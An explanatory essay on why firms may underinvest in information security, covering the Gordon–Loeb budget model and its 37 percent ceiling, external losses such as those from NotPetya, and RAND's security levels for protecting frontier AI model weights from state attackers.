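# Why firms spend too little on information security, and whether frontier AI developers do

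## What it means for a firm to spend too little on security

Information security is the protection of data and computer systems against people who would steal, alter or disable them. Firms pay for it to make future losses less likely or less severe. Since about 2000, some economists and computer scientists have argued that firms spend too little on it, mainly because a breach (a successful intrusion into a firm's systems or data) often hurts people outside the firm. Governments have taken up this argument. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, warned that these losses to others may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms. On that view, a firm can spend the right amount for its own interests and still spend too little for the country as a whole.

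The same question now arises for the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose work foreign intelligence services may want to steal. We can only judge whether any of these firms spends too little by comparing its spending with a benchmark. There are several possible benchmarks, and the answer depends on which one we choose.

### One firm's budget

A security budget pays for backups, guarded server rooms, login systems that require a second proof of identity, staff who install software updates, and outside testers who try to break in. Each of these lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, though none stops every attack.

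Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, work through the choice of how much to spend on security for an invented maker of household appliances with 12,000 employees. The company keeps separate databases for groups such as customers, employees and business partners. For each database it estimates L, the most it could lose in a breach, including the cost of finding and repairing the damage, sales lost through a worse reputation, and successful lawsuits. It also estimates the vulnerability, v, which is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is v multiplied by L. A database with a possible loss of $100 million and a vulnerability of 20 percent has an expected loss of $20 million. This is the average loss across many such companies, each of which would lose either a great deal or nothing.

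The figures in the example's table come from assuming that spending z million dollars on the database's security cuts the probability of a breach from v to v/(1 + z).

| Total spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $20.0 million | – |
| $1 million | 10% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| $2 million | 6.7% | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
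| $3 million | 5% | $5.0 million | $1.7 million |
| $4 million | 4% | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $5 million | 3.3% | $3.3 million | $0.7 million |

The last column shows the marginal benefit, the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of spending. It shrinks because a sensible firm makes the cheapest and most useful repairs first. The fourth million saves exactly what it costs and the fifth saves less, so the company should stop at $4 million. This is its private optimum, the level at which spending one more dollar reduces the firm's own expected loss by one dollar. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a well-known formula for security budgets, the optimum is the same point on a smooth curve.

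At its private optimum the company still runs a 4 percent risk. To cut that to 1 percent, it would have to raise its total spending to $19 million, paying $15 million more to save $3 million in expected losses. No finite budget in this example brings the risk to zero. Economists do not treat zero risk as the goal because a firm that aimed for it would keep spending well past the point where an extra dollar of security saves less than a dollar in expected losses.

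A breach is therefore poor evidence of a bad budget. If 25 companies all spent the right amount on such a database, on average one would still suffer a breach. A company that spent nothing would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

### When other people bear part of the loss

So far the example counts only the private loss, the part of a breach's cost that falls on the company itself. Suppose the database holds customers' personal records, and thieves who obtained them would defraud those customers of $400 million that nobody would pay back. (This figure is invented and is not part of the published example.) That $400 million is the external loss, the part that falls on others without compensation. The division between private and external loss depends partly on the law, because a customer who sues and wins damages shifts some of the external loss to the company.

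If customers' losses are included, a breach costs $500 million, and the expected loss before any security spending is $100 million. The fifth million dollars of spending saves the company only $0.7 million, but it saves the company and its customers $3.3 million together. Spending is worthwhile up to $9 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to 2 percent. This is the social optimum, where one more dollar of spending reduces total expected losses by one dollar. The company will still stop at $4 million, because most of the benefit of the next $5 million goes to customers, who do not pay for it.

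Moore and Anderson (2011) describe a real example of this structure in *Economics and Internet Security*. In a long power cut, an electricity company loses some revenue, but its customers lose far more. Moore and Anderson therefore expect electricity companies to underinvest in protecting their control systems. They infer this from the companies' incentives; measuring the gap would require figures for both kinds of loss.

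### Three claims that share one word

People who say that a firm underinvests in security may mean any of three things.

Spending too little may mean that a firm spends less than its own interest requires. A manager who wrongly put the vulnerability of the appliance maker's database at 5 percent would, using the same formula, stop after the first million. Another $3 million would have cut the company's expected loss by $6 million. Better information would correct this mistake without making anyone worse off. Such mistakes may be common. Moore and Anderson review a model in which a firm does not know which of its weak points an attacker will find cheapest to exploit, and they judge that this uncertainty can explain low spending as well as external losses can. They add that it may be sensible for such a firm to wait for an attack to reveal the weak point and then repair it, so low spending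 under uncertainty is not always a mistake.

They may instead mean that the firm spends less than the social optimum. Even with perfect figures, the appliance maker would stop at $4 million, because it has made no error. Closing the gap requires making the company liable for its customers' losses, subsidising its defences or ordering it to spend more.

A firm may also spend too little to meet a fixed standard, which is a list of required measures or a stated degree of protection that someone has set without working out either optimum. This can be true when the other two claims are false. Suppose the appliance maker has another database with the same possible loss and the same vulnerability, but it holds only the company's own unpublished designs. A thief who copied them would hurt only the company, so the external loss is zero and the private and social optimums are both $4 million. The company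 spends that amount. If an industry body then requires a breach probability of no more than 1 percent, the company would need to spend $19 million, so it is $15 million short of the standard. Spending the extra $15 million would prevent only $3 million of expected loss, all of it the company's own.

A firm can also meet a standard and still spend too little. If the industry body required only a 5 percent probability, the company could meet the standard for the customer database with $3 million, which is less than its own optimum and a third of the social optimum. Whether a firm complies with a standard therefore doesn't show whether it spends the right amount, unless whoever wrote the standard based it on an estimate of the losses.

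### How the field began

The economic study of information security is usually dated to *Why Information Security is Hard*, a conference paper of December 2001 by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. The paper argued that "perverse incentives" were at least as much to blame for poor security as the technical shortcomings usually blamed for it. Anderson's leading example was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, which shows that a larger security budget does not always mean better protection.

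*Security Economics*, Anderson's (2012) account of the field's origins, traces them to his 1993 paper, which noted the difference between British and American banks, and to a meeting in May 2000 with the economist Hal Varian. Varian had observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protected the machine from attack, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Also in 2000, according to Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed a trade in vulnerability credits modelled on carbon credits.

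In October 2006 the journal *Science* published Anderson and Moore's review of the field, *The Economics of Information Security*. They wrote that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are most prone to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. The comparison with bad design is a judgement based on cases and models, not a count of failures by cause. The field grew quickly, and by 2012 it had more than 100 active researchers by Anderson's estimate.

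### Frontier AI developers and the five security levels

Most of this early work concerned banks, software companies and home computers, and most of the attackers in it wanted money. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability then available, also has to consider state attackers. These are intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, that pursue national aims and need not make a profit.

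The asset most worth stealing is a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and technical skill, and cites estimated costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights can skip that training and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimates that running it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

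RAND, an American policy research organisation, distinguishes two reasons for protecting model weights. Developers have always had a commercial motive. If future models affect national security, the public also has an interest in protecting them, and the level of security that is best for a developer may not be enough for the public. People disagree about how much protection the commercial motive alone provides.

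RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give developers and governments a common scale. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. The table combines the levels with RAND's description of the attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report, reprints that description.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
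|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
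| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. Defence becomes harder at each level. RAND's model systems have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the developer also stores the weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except where it needs them to serve customers.

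The upper levels have weaker support than the lower ones. RAND built the scale from published sources and interviews with about 30 specialists, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

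In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has since begun to work out what SL5 would require. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what developers must start years ahead, such as special buildings and secure chips. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to have SL5 in operation within six months of deciding they need it. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

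RAND's levels are a fixed standard in the sense described above. They tie a set of measures to a class of attacker without weighing the cost of the measures against the losses they would prevent, and RAND states that the levels do not by themselves imply how much security a developer ought to have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave the organisations that use it to weigh costs and benefits. By RAND's account, every developer in the world was below SL5 in 2024. Showing that a particular developer therefore underinvests, for itself or for society, would require knowing how likely a state is to attempt the theft, how far extra spending would lower its chance of success, and who would lose how much if it succeeded. Outsiders also cannot be sure which level a developer has reached, because developers do not publish it,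 as a speaker on data-centre security remarked in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI.

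## The Gordon–Loeb model of the best security budget

The appliance maker found its budget by adding a million dollars at a time until the next million no longer paid for itself. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) expresses that search as a formula. Its model gives the private optimum, which leaves out other people's losses. The model has become the standard reference for theoretical work on security budgets, and most of the work discussed below changes one of its assumptions.

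### What goes into the model

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm that wants to protect one body of information, such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website. A breach costs the firm λ dollars. Someone attempts a breach with probability t, and an attempt succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security. They hold t constant because a firm usually has more control over its own weaknesses than over its attackers. This lets them combine t and λ into a single term, L = tλ, so a $200 million loss with an even chance of an attempt gives L = $100 million. The expected loss before any new spending is vL.

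The worked examples below use invented numbers. Unless stated otherwise, they treat an attempted breach as certain, so L is the full loss from a breach and v is the probability of one.

Spending, z, buys security on top of whatever the firm already has. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds once the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb require three things of this function:

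- S(z, 0) = 0. Information that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- S(0, v) = v. If the firm spends nothing more, its vulnerability does not change.
- Each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before it. In calculus terms, the first derivative S_z is negative and the second derivative S_zz is positive. As spending grows, S comes as close to zero as one likes without reaching it.

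Gordon and Loeb also assume that S is smooth, so that a small sum always buys a small improvement. The firm makes all its spending decisions at one moment. It is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes and would as soon lose $1 million for certain as run a 1 percent risk of losing $100 million. This poorly describes a firm facing ruin, so they restrict the model to losses below some very large amount. They say they do not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses.

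### The rule for the last dollar

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L. The firm therefore chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

This is the same as minimising S(z, v)L + z, the expected loss that remains plus the cost of security. Differentiating with respect to z and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition for the best budget, z*:

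−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

This is the appliance maker's stopping rule in symbols. The left side is the loss that the last dollar prevents, and the right side is the dollar itself. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best budget is zero.

Two results don't depend on the particular choice of S. The best budget rises with L, because a larger loss makes each reduction in probability worth more. It also stays below vL, because security cannot save more than the whole expected loss. To calculate the budget, the firm has to know the shape of S, and Gordon and Loeb work through two families of functions that satisfy their requirements.

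### When each dollar does more for a more exposed asset

The first family is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α is greater than zero and β is at least 1. Both parameters measure how productive the spending is. The last dollar lowers S by αβv/(αz + 1)^(β+1). Multiplying that by L, setting it equal to 1 and solving for z gives

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

whenever αβvL is greater than 1. Otherwise the firm should spend nothing.

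If L = $100 million, v = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 1 per million dollars, the formula gives √50 − 1, so the firm should spend about $6.1 million. This lowers the probability of a breach from 50 percent to about 7 percent, and the expected loss from $50 million to $7.1 million. Security and remaining losses together cost the firm $13.1 million on average, compared with $50 million if it spends nothing.

The appliance maker's table also used this family, with v = 0.2. The formula gives a best budget of about $3.5 million instead of the table's $4 million because it compares cost and benefit dollar by dollar rather than in steps of $1 million.

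Moderate mistakes are not very costly in this example. The firm's total expected cost would be $15.4 million if it spent half the best amount and $15.9 million if it spent double. An outsider who saw a firm spending $4 million or $9 million on such an asset would have trouble showing that the choice had lost the firm much money.

### Why a very exposed asset may deserve nothing

In the first family a dollar of security prevents more loss when the asset is more vulnerable, so the best budget always rises with v once it is worth spending anything. The second family behaves differently:

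S(z, v) = v^(αz+1)

Here the first-order condition gives

z* = ln[1/(−αvL ln v)]/(α ln v)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies when −αvL ln v, the loss that the first dollar prevents, is greater than 1.

With L = $100 million, α = 0.1 per million dollars and v = 0.5, the first dollar prevents $3.47 of expected loss. The best budget is about $17.9 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to about 14 percent. If v is 0.95, the first dollar prevents only 49 cents of expected loss and later dollars prevent even less, so the best budget is zero, even though the expected loss is $95 million.

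This happens because, under this function, an asset that is almost certain to be breached is very expensive to protect. Spending $10 million would cut a breach probability from 50 percent to 25 percent, but halving a probability of 95 percent would take about $135 million, which is more than the firm could lose in the breach. With these numbers, spending pays only when v is between about 3 and 89 percent.

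The table compares the two families at the parameter values used above. The percentages in brackets show the best budget as a share of the expected loss. The important comparison is within each column, as v changes. The dollar amounts can't be compared between the families because their values of α differ.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss before spending | Best budget, first family | Best budget, second family |
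|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | $0.4 million (21%) | $0 |
| 20% | $20 million | $3.5 million (17%) | $7.3 million (36%) |
| 50% | $50 million | $6.1 million (12%) | $17.9 million (36%) |
| 80% | $80 million | $7.9 million (10%) | $26.0 million (32%) |
| 95% | $95 million | $8.7 million (9%) | $0 |

Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and outside contacts may know of the plan that the firm could not afford to watch them all, and even mild secrecy may cost more than it is worth. They advise managers to consider how much spending would reduce the expected loss, rather than the size of that loss. Under the second family, this usually means concentrating on moderately vulnerable assets.

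Whether the advice applies depends on why an asset is exposed. The business unit's secret is exposed because it could leak by too many routes. A server may be exposed only because nobody has installed the updates, and then the first few dollars are unusually effective. The appliance-maker example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* resembles the second case, because it assumes that spending works best on the most vulnerable databases. A database with a $100 million possible loss still gets less money at a vulnerability of 80 percent ($3 million) than at 60 percent ($4 million), but only because the first $3 million has already removed nearly all the risk.

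*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a condition that rules out the zero result for highly exposed assets. If an extra dollar always lowers the breach probability by at least as much when v is higher, the best budget never falls as v rises. The first family meets this condition, but the second fails it near v = 1. At v = 1, the second formula makes security spending useless by construction, since 1 raised to any power is still 1. The model therefore shows that neglecting a very exposed asset can be rational, but whether it is rational in a given case depends on how much spending reduces the breach probability there, which has to be measured.

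### The 37 percent ceiling

The model's best-known result is that the best budget in both families is at most 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. (Here e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.) In the first family, the largest possible share is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25 percent when β = 1, 30 percent when β = 2, and approaches 1/e as β grows. In the second family, the share can reach exactly 1/e.

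Lelarge explained why two unrelated formulas give the same bound by proving that it holds for every breach function that is log-convex in spending. This means that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. The condition is stricter than the original assumption, which only required each dollar to remove a smaller absolute amount of risk than the last.

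The proof is short. Suppose the firm has spent its best amount, z*, and call the expected loss that remains R. The last dollar removed one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what was left. If every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, the expected loss before any spending must have been at least R·e^(z*/R). So

vL ≥ R·e^(z*/R)

and dividing z* by each side gives

z*/(vL) ≤ (z*/R)·e^(−z*/R)

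The right side has the form y·e^(−y), which has a maximum of 1/e at y = 1. The firm therefore reaches the ceiling only when its security spending equals the expected loss that remains. It then spends 37 percent of the original expected loss on security, still expects to lose another 37 percent, and is better off by the remaining 26 percent.

Lelarge also offers a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. Suppose a firm can choose from many protections that work independently. If one lets half of all attacks through and another lets a fifth through, the two together let through a tenth. A sensible firm first buys whatever removes the largest fraction of the risk per dollar and then works down the list, so the fraction removed per dollar falls. The argument is exact only if the firm can buy part of a protection. Baryshnikov (2012) also generalised the result in *IT Security Investment and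 Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits both mathematicians with extending it to many breach functions.

The 37 percent is a ceiling, and a firm that used it as a target would often overspend badly. In the first example above, the expected loss was $50 million and the best budget was 12 percent of it. Spending 37 percent, or $18.4 million, would be three times the best amount and would raise the firm's total expected cost from $13.1 million to about $21 million. Gordon and Loeb write that the best share is typically much lower than the maximum.

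The ceiling also applies to the expected loss, vL, which can be far smaller than the loss a breach would cause. For a $100 million asset with a vulnerability of 5 percent, the ceiling is $1.8 million. It covers only spending on top of existing protection, so dividing a firm's whole security budget by its losses doesn't test it.

### Where the ceiling fails

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their three requirements. It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample by considering threats that a firm can remove completely. If b is the sum that would remove the threat, the breach function is

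S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below b, and zero from there on. Spending still has diminishing returns in absolute terms. But as the firm approaches b, each dollar removes a larger and larger fraction of the risk that remains, so the function is not log-convex and Lelarge's proof does not apply.

For this family, the largest share of the expected loss that a firm should spend is ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1). The original model requires a continuous second derivative, so Willemson needs k to be greater than 2, which means the share can approach 50 percent but not reach it. In the limiting case of k = 2, with L = $100 million, v = 0.5 and b = $50 million, the best budget is $25 million, half the expected loss, and it leaves a breach probability of 12.5 percent.

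The only remaining difference from the original model is that S reaches zero, which Gordon and Loeb do not allow. Willemson therefore replaces the part of the curve beyond the best budget with one that approaches zero without reaching it. The best budget does not change, and the counterexample now satisfies all the original requirements.

Willemson then drops only the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, which he regards as unnecessary. That allows any k above 1, and the best share approaches 100 percent as k approaches 1. At k = 1.1 it is already 79 percent. When k is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar buys nearly the same reduction until the threat is gone. If the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

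Kjell Hausken had earlier exceeded the 37 percent limit by making a larger change to the model. According to Willemson, Hausken dropped the requirement of diminishing returns and used, among others, a logistic function, in which the first dollars achieve little, later ones achieve more, and only then do returns diminish. In a building with two unlocked doors, for example, locking one barely slows a burglar, but locking both removes most of the danger. A firm in that position should either spend enough to lock both doors or spend nothing, so a small change in its circumstances can move its best budget from zero to a large sum.

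Fixed costs also weaken the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb note that an unavoidable cost F adds F/vL to the share of the expected loss, vL, that a firm should spend, and that if F is large enough, the firm does best to spend nothing.

These counterexamples show what is mathematically possible, but like the two original families of functions, they are not based on data about real defences. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think any function in either original family describes how vulnerability falls in an actual firm. The 37 percent figure is therefore a reasonable guide where a firm buys separate protections one after another, but a poor one where protections work only in combination or where a fixed sum would end the threat.

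### What the model leaves out, and recent extensions

To use the model, a firm needs figures for t, v, λ and the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities, and that huge losses are hard to estimate. Their paper opens with a survey in which 91 percent of respondents had detected breaches within a year and those who gave figures had lost more than $2 million on average. They conclude from this, without estimating the model's inputs, that many firms appear to invest too little. Their model does not support that inference, since a firm at its private optimum also suffers breaches.

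They also note that the model omits cases where a single protection covers several bodies of information with linked risks, and cases where senior managers and the firm's security chief want different things. Attackers in the model do not change their plans when defences improve. Against a rational attacker, a firm can benefit from investing up to the full potential loss, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

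The original model also doesn't allow the attacker to give up and go elsewhere. The researcher Kanta Matsuura added this possibility by letting spending reduce t, the chance of an attempt, as well as v. The best budget at high vulnerability can then rise above zero, because the firm can make an attack less likely even if it can't do much to make one fail. Take the second family again with α = 0.1 per million dollars and v = 0.95. Suppose the breach would cost $200 million and t is one half, which leaves L at $100 million. If spending lowers t by the same kind of formula, with the same productivity, the best budget rises from zero to about $26 million.

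In the original model, the firm also chooses its spending only once, whereas real firms can wait, learn and spend again. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and allows the breach function to jump. In this version, the prospect of a disruptive technology may lower the best level of spending.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the firm adjust its spending continuously. Security is a stock that loses value as technology ages. If it loses a fraction ρ of its value each year, the firm must spend ρH a year to stay at level H. The breach function depends on the current stock instead of the single payment used in the original model.

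Attacks also come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new software flaw. Callegaro and colleagues model this by having each attack raise the likelihood of another, an effect that fades with time. In one simulation they plot, the base rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, each attack adds 9 to the rate, and that increase decays at a rate of 15. By their formula, the long-run average is 67.5 attacks per unit of time, two and a half times the base rate. A firm that can see a wave beginning should spend more while it lasts. In their numerical results, this policy does significantly better than a fixed plan or one that treats attacks as unrelated.

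They cite studies of recorded breaches and attacks to support the clustering, but they have less evidence for their treatment of losses. They assume that breaches during a wave cost no more than breaches at other times. They admit that this may be unrealistic, but keep the assumption partly because there is too little public data on losses to replace it.

*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) applies the model to a policy that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced in December 2025. The ministry plans to rate firms' security from three to five stars and publish the ratings so that companies can check their suppliers. Three stars require a self-declaration confirmed by a security expert, and four require certification by an outside body. A firm earns a star only once its spending reaches a threshold,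 so it chooses among a few fixed amounts instead of adjusting its spending continuously.

The rating also gives firms a reason to spend apart from their own breach losses. As more companies adopt the system, suppliers without stars lose customers and those with more stars gain them. Kanai and Matsuura conclude that firms would join at three stars mainly to avoid exclusion from the market, and would move up to four mainly to win new business. Their simulations also suggest that if government subsidies make three stars very cheap, firms may stop there because the step to four looks less attractive by comparison.

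## Losses that fall on people outside the firm

The Gordon–Loeb model leaves out external losses. These are a type of externality, which is an effect of a decision on people who took no part in it and who neither pay nor receive anything for it. How far external losses push a firm's budget below the social optimum depends on their size and on how much they would fall if the firm spent more.

### Which losses count as external

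The clearest case is when attackers hijack someone's machine and use it to harm strangers. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords. That October, attackers used these devices to flood the servers of Dyn, which provided technical services to websites. People had trouble reaching Twitter, Amazon and Netflix for much of the day, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The owners of the devices had no dealings with Dyn, so no contract made them liable for the damage. Stolen model weights could likewise be used to harm people who had never dealt with the developer.

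When customer records are stolen, the losses fall partly on the firm and partly on others. In 2014 intruders took the details of about 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot. By 2017 the breach had cost the company roughly $300 million. The banks and credit unions that had issued the cards had to refund fraud and replace cards, at a cost the Council puts at $440 million. That figure relies on an estimate of $8 per card by the credit unions' trade association, which had an interest in a high number. Home Depot later settled with the affected credit unions. Whatever it paid them became a loss to the company, so adding the two totals may count some money twice.

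When a supplier's outage halts a customer's operations, the customer's loss is external unless the price in their contract reflected the risk. Suppose a factory can buy parts from a supplier that promises compensation for outages or, for $1 million a year less, from one that promises none. If the factory understands the risk and takes the cheaper contract, its loss in a later outage is not external, because the discount paid it for bearing the risk. If the factory had no way to tell how weak the supplier's security was, the price does not reflect the risk and the loss is external.

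Some of a firm's losses, however, are not losses to society. If an online shop goes down for a day and its customers buy from a rival, the rival gains most of what the shop loses. The shop will still pay to protect those sales, so a firm may even spend more on threats of this kind than is best for society.

### Adding external losses to the model

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, include a paper that extends the Gordon–Loeb model to externalities. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb wrote it with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. The loss L now has two parts, the private loss L_P and the external loss L_E. The firm still minimises S(z, v)L_P + z, but the best budget for society minimises

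S(z, v)(L_P + L_E) + z

If z* is the private optimum and z** is the social optimum, the two conditions for the last dollar are

−S_z(z*, v)L_P = 1

−S_z(z**, v)(L_P + L_E) = 1

At the private optimum, the last dollar saves the firm one dollar and saves outsiders L_E/L_P dollars.

In the earlier example, an asset had a private loss of $100 million and a vulnerability of 50 percent, and the firm's best budget was about $6.1 million under the first family of breach functions (with α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1). If a breach would also cost outsiders $300 million, the last dollar of that budget would reduce outsiders' expected losses by three dollars. The socially optimal budget would be √(0.5 × 400) − 1, or about $13.1 million.

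| | At the private optimum | At the social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $6.1 million | $13.1 million |
| Probability of a breach | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| Firm's expected loss | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $21.2 million | $10.6 million |
| Total expected cost | $34.4 million | $27.3 million |

The small difference in the last column is due to rounding. Spending the extra $7 million halves the probability of a breach and prevents about $14 million of expected losses. Only $3.5 million of that saving goes to the firm, so a firm that chose the social optimum would be about $3.5 million worse off on average.

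Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior finance, technology and security executives about how they decided what to spend on security, and concluded that the executives gave little, if any, consideration to losses outside the firm. The interviews don't show how much more firms would spend if they had to bear those losses themselves.

Under the extension, the 37 percent ceiling applies to everyone's expected losses, v(L_P + L_E), so the most that society could want a firm to spend rises by 37 percent of the expected external loss. In the example, this maximum rises by about $55 million, while the best budget rises by only $7 million. But the ceiling limits the social optimum itself, and the gap between the private and social optimum can exceed 37 percent of the expected external loss, as a later example shows.

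### What NotPetya cost the victims' customers

The most detailed evidence on external losses comes from the NotPetya attack of June 2017, in which Russian military intelligence released a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. The program entered through accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reports, and reached large multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers. The drug company Merck, which lost about $670 million, could not fill orders for some vaccines.

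In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied the companies that depended on these victims. They identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, and used a database of business relationships to find 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They then compared the change in the customers' profits after the attack with the change at unconnected firms of similar size in the same industry and country, a method called difference-in-differences. In their example, two similar American firms make medical equipment, but one ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor that escaped the attack. The first firm's own characteristics are unlikely to have caused Maersk's trouble, so if its profits fall behind the second firm's after June 2017, the attack is the likely reason. Before the attack, profits at the customers and at the unconnected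 firms had followed similar trends.

After the attack, the customers' annual operating profits fell, relative to the comparison firms, by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of what the median firm in the sample earned. The estimate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Customers with only one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the affected customers' own customers. The affected customers used up cash and borrowed more, which let them avoid cutting jobs or investment.

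The eight companies reported losses of $1.8 billion, and Crosignani and colleagues estimate that their customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much. The journal version, *Pirates without borders* (2023), keeps that ratio. The evidence that customers suffered losses is stronger than the evidence for the amount. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, a news report on the same research, gives roughly double the figure in the 2021 revision.

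Converting the statistical result into dollars requires strong assumptions. The $7.3 billion figure is 1.3 percent of the customers' combined profits, calculated from the study's averages. A fall of 1.3 percentage points of assets at every customer would instead total more than $100 billion a year. The statistical comparison weights small and large customers equally, so it cannot be used to estimate the losses of the largest customers, which make up most of any total.

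The customers' loss also may not have been entirely external. Some customers may have accepted the risk of an outage in return for years of lower prices. The comparison would miss this, because the discount would have raised their profits both before and after the attack. Some of the customers' lost sales may also have gone to the comparison firms, which would widen the measured difference without a matching loss to society. The companies that NotPetya hit also bore part of the damage, since affected customers became more likely to leave them for other suppliers.

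### Estimates for whole economies

National estimates cover many more attacks but give less information about who bears the losses. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31 to 0.58 percent of GDP. It took news of 290 incidents at 186 companies between 2000 and January 2017 and measured how far each company's share price fell relative to the market over the following seven days. The companies lost 0.8 percent of their value on average. The mean loss was $498 million per incident and the median was $15 million, so a few very large losses dominate the mean. To reach a national total, the Council combined its findings with an outside estimate of how often firms suffer serious breaches.

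The sample consists mostly of large companies whose troubles made the financial news, and it leaves out breaches that nobody discovered or disclosed. Share prices also measure only shareholders' losses, which is a greater problem for studying externalities. The Council found that thefts of personal data lowered share prices by an average of 0.56 percent, while thefts of intellectual property, of which it had just five cases, lowered them by 6.32 percent. It believes personal data thefts have a small effect because customers and employees bear most of the harm. But the effect would also be small if these thefts did little harm to anyone.

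The Council also looked for losses at other companies after the breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau that lost the records of more than 140 million people in 2017. In the seven trading days after the announcement, shares in its rivals TransUnion and Experian fell by more than 18 percent relative to the market. Equifax may have caused some of this loss, since worried consumers froze their credit at all three bureaus. Investors may also have decided that the rivals' own security was weak, and a fall for that reason is not a loss that Equifax imposed.

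Some totals have a much weaker basis. In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year, about 7 percent of American GDP. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, thinks this is probably an extreme overestimate but says the true cost is unknown. Banks and other victims have reasons to hide their losses, while many in the security industry are eager to play up threats.

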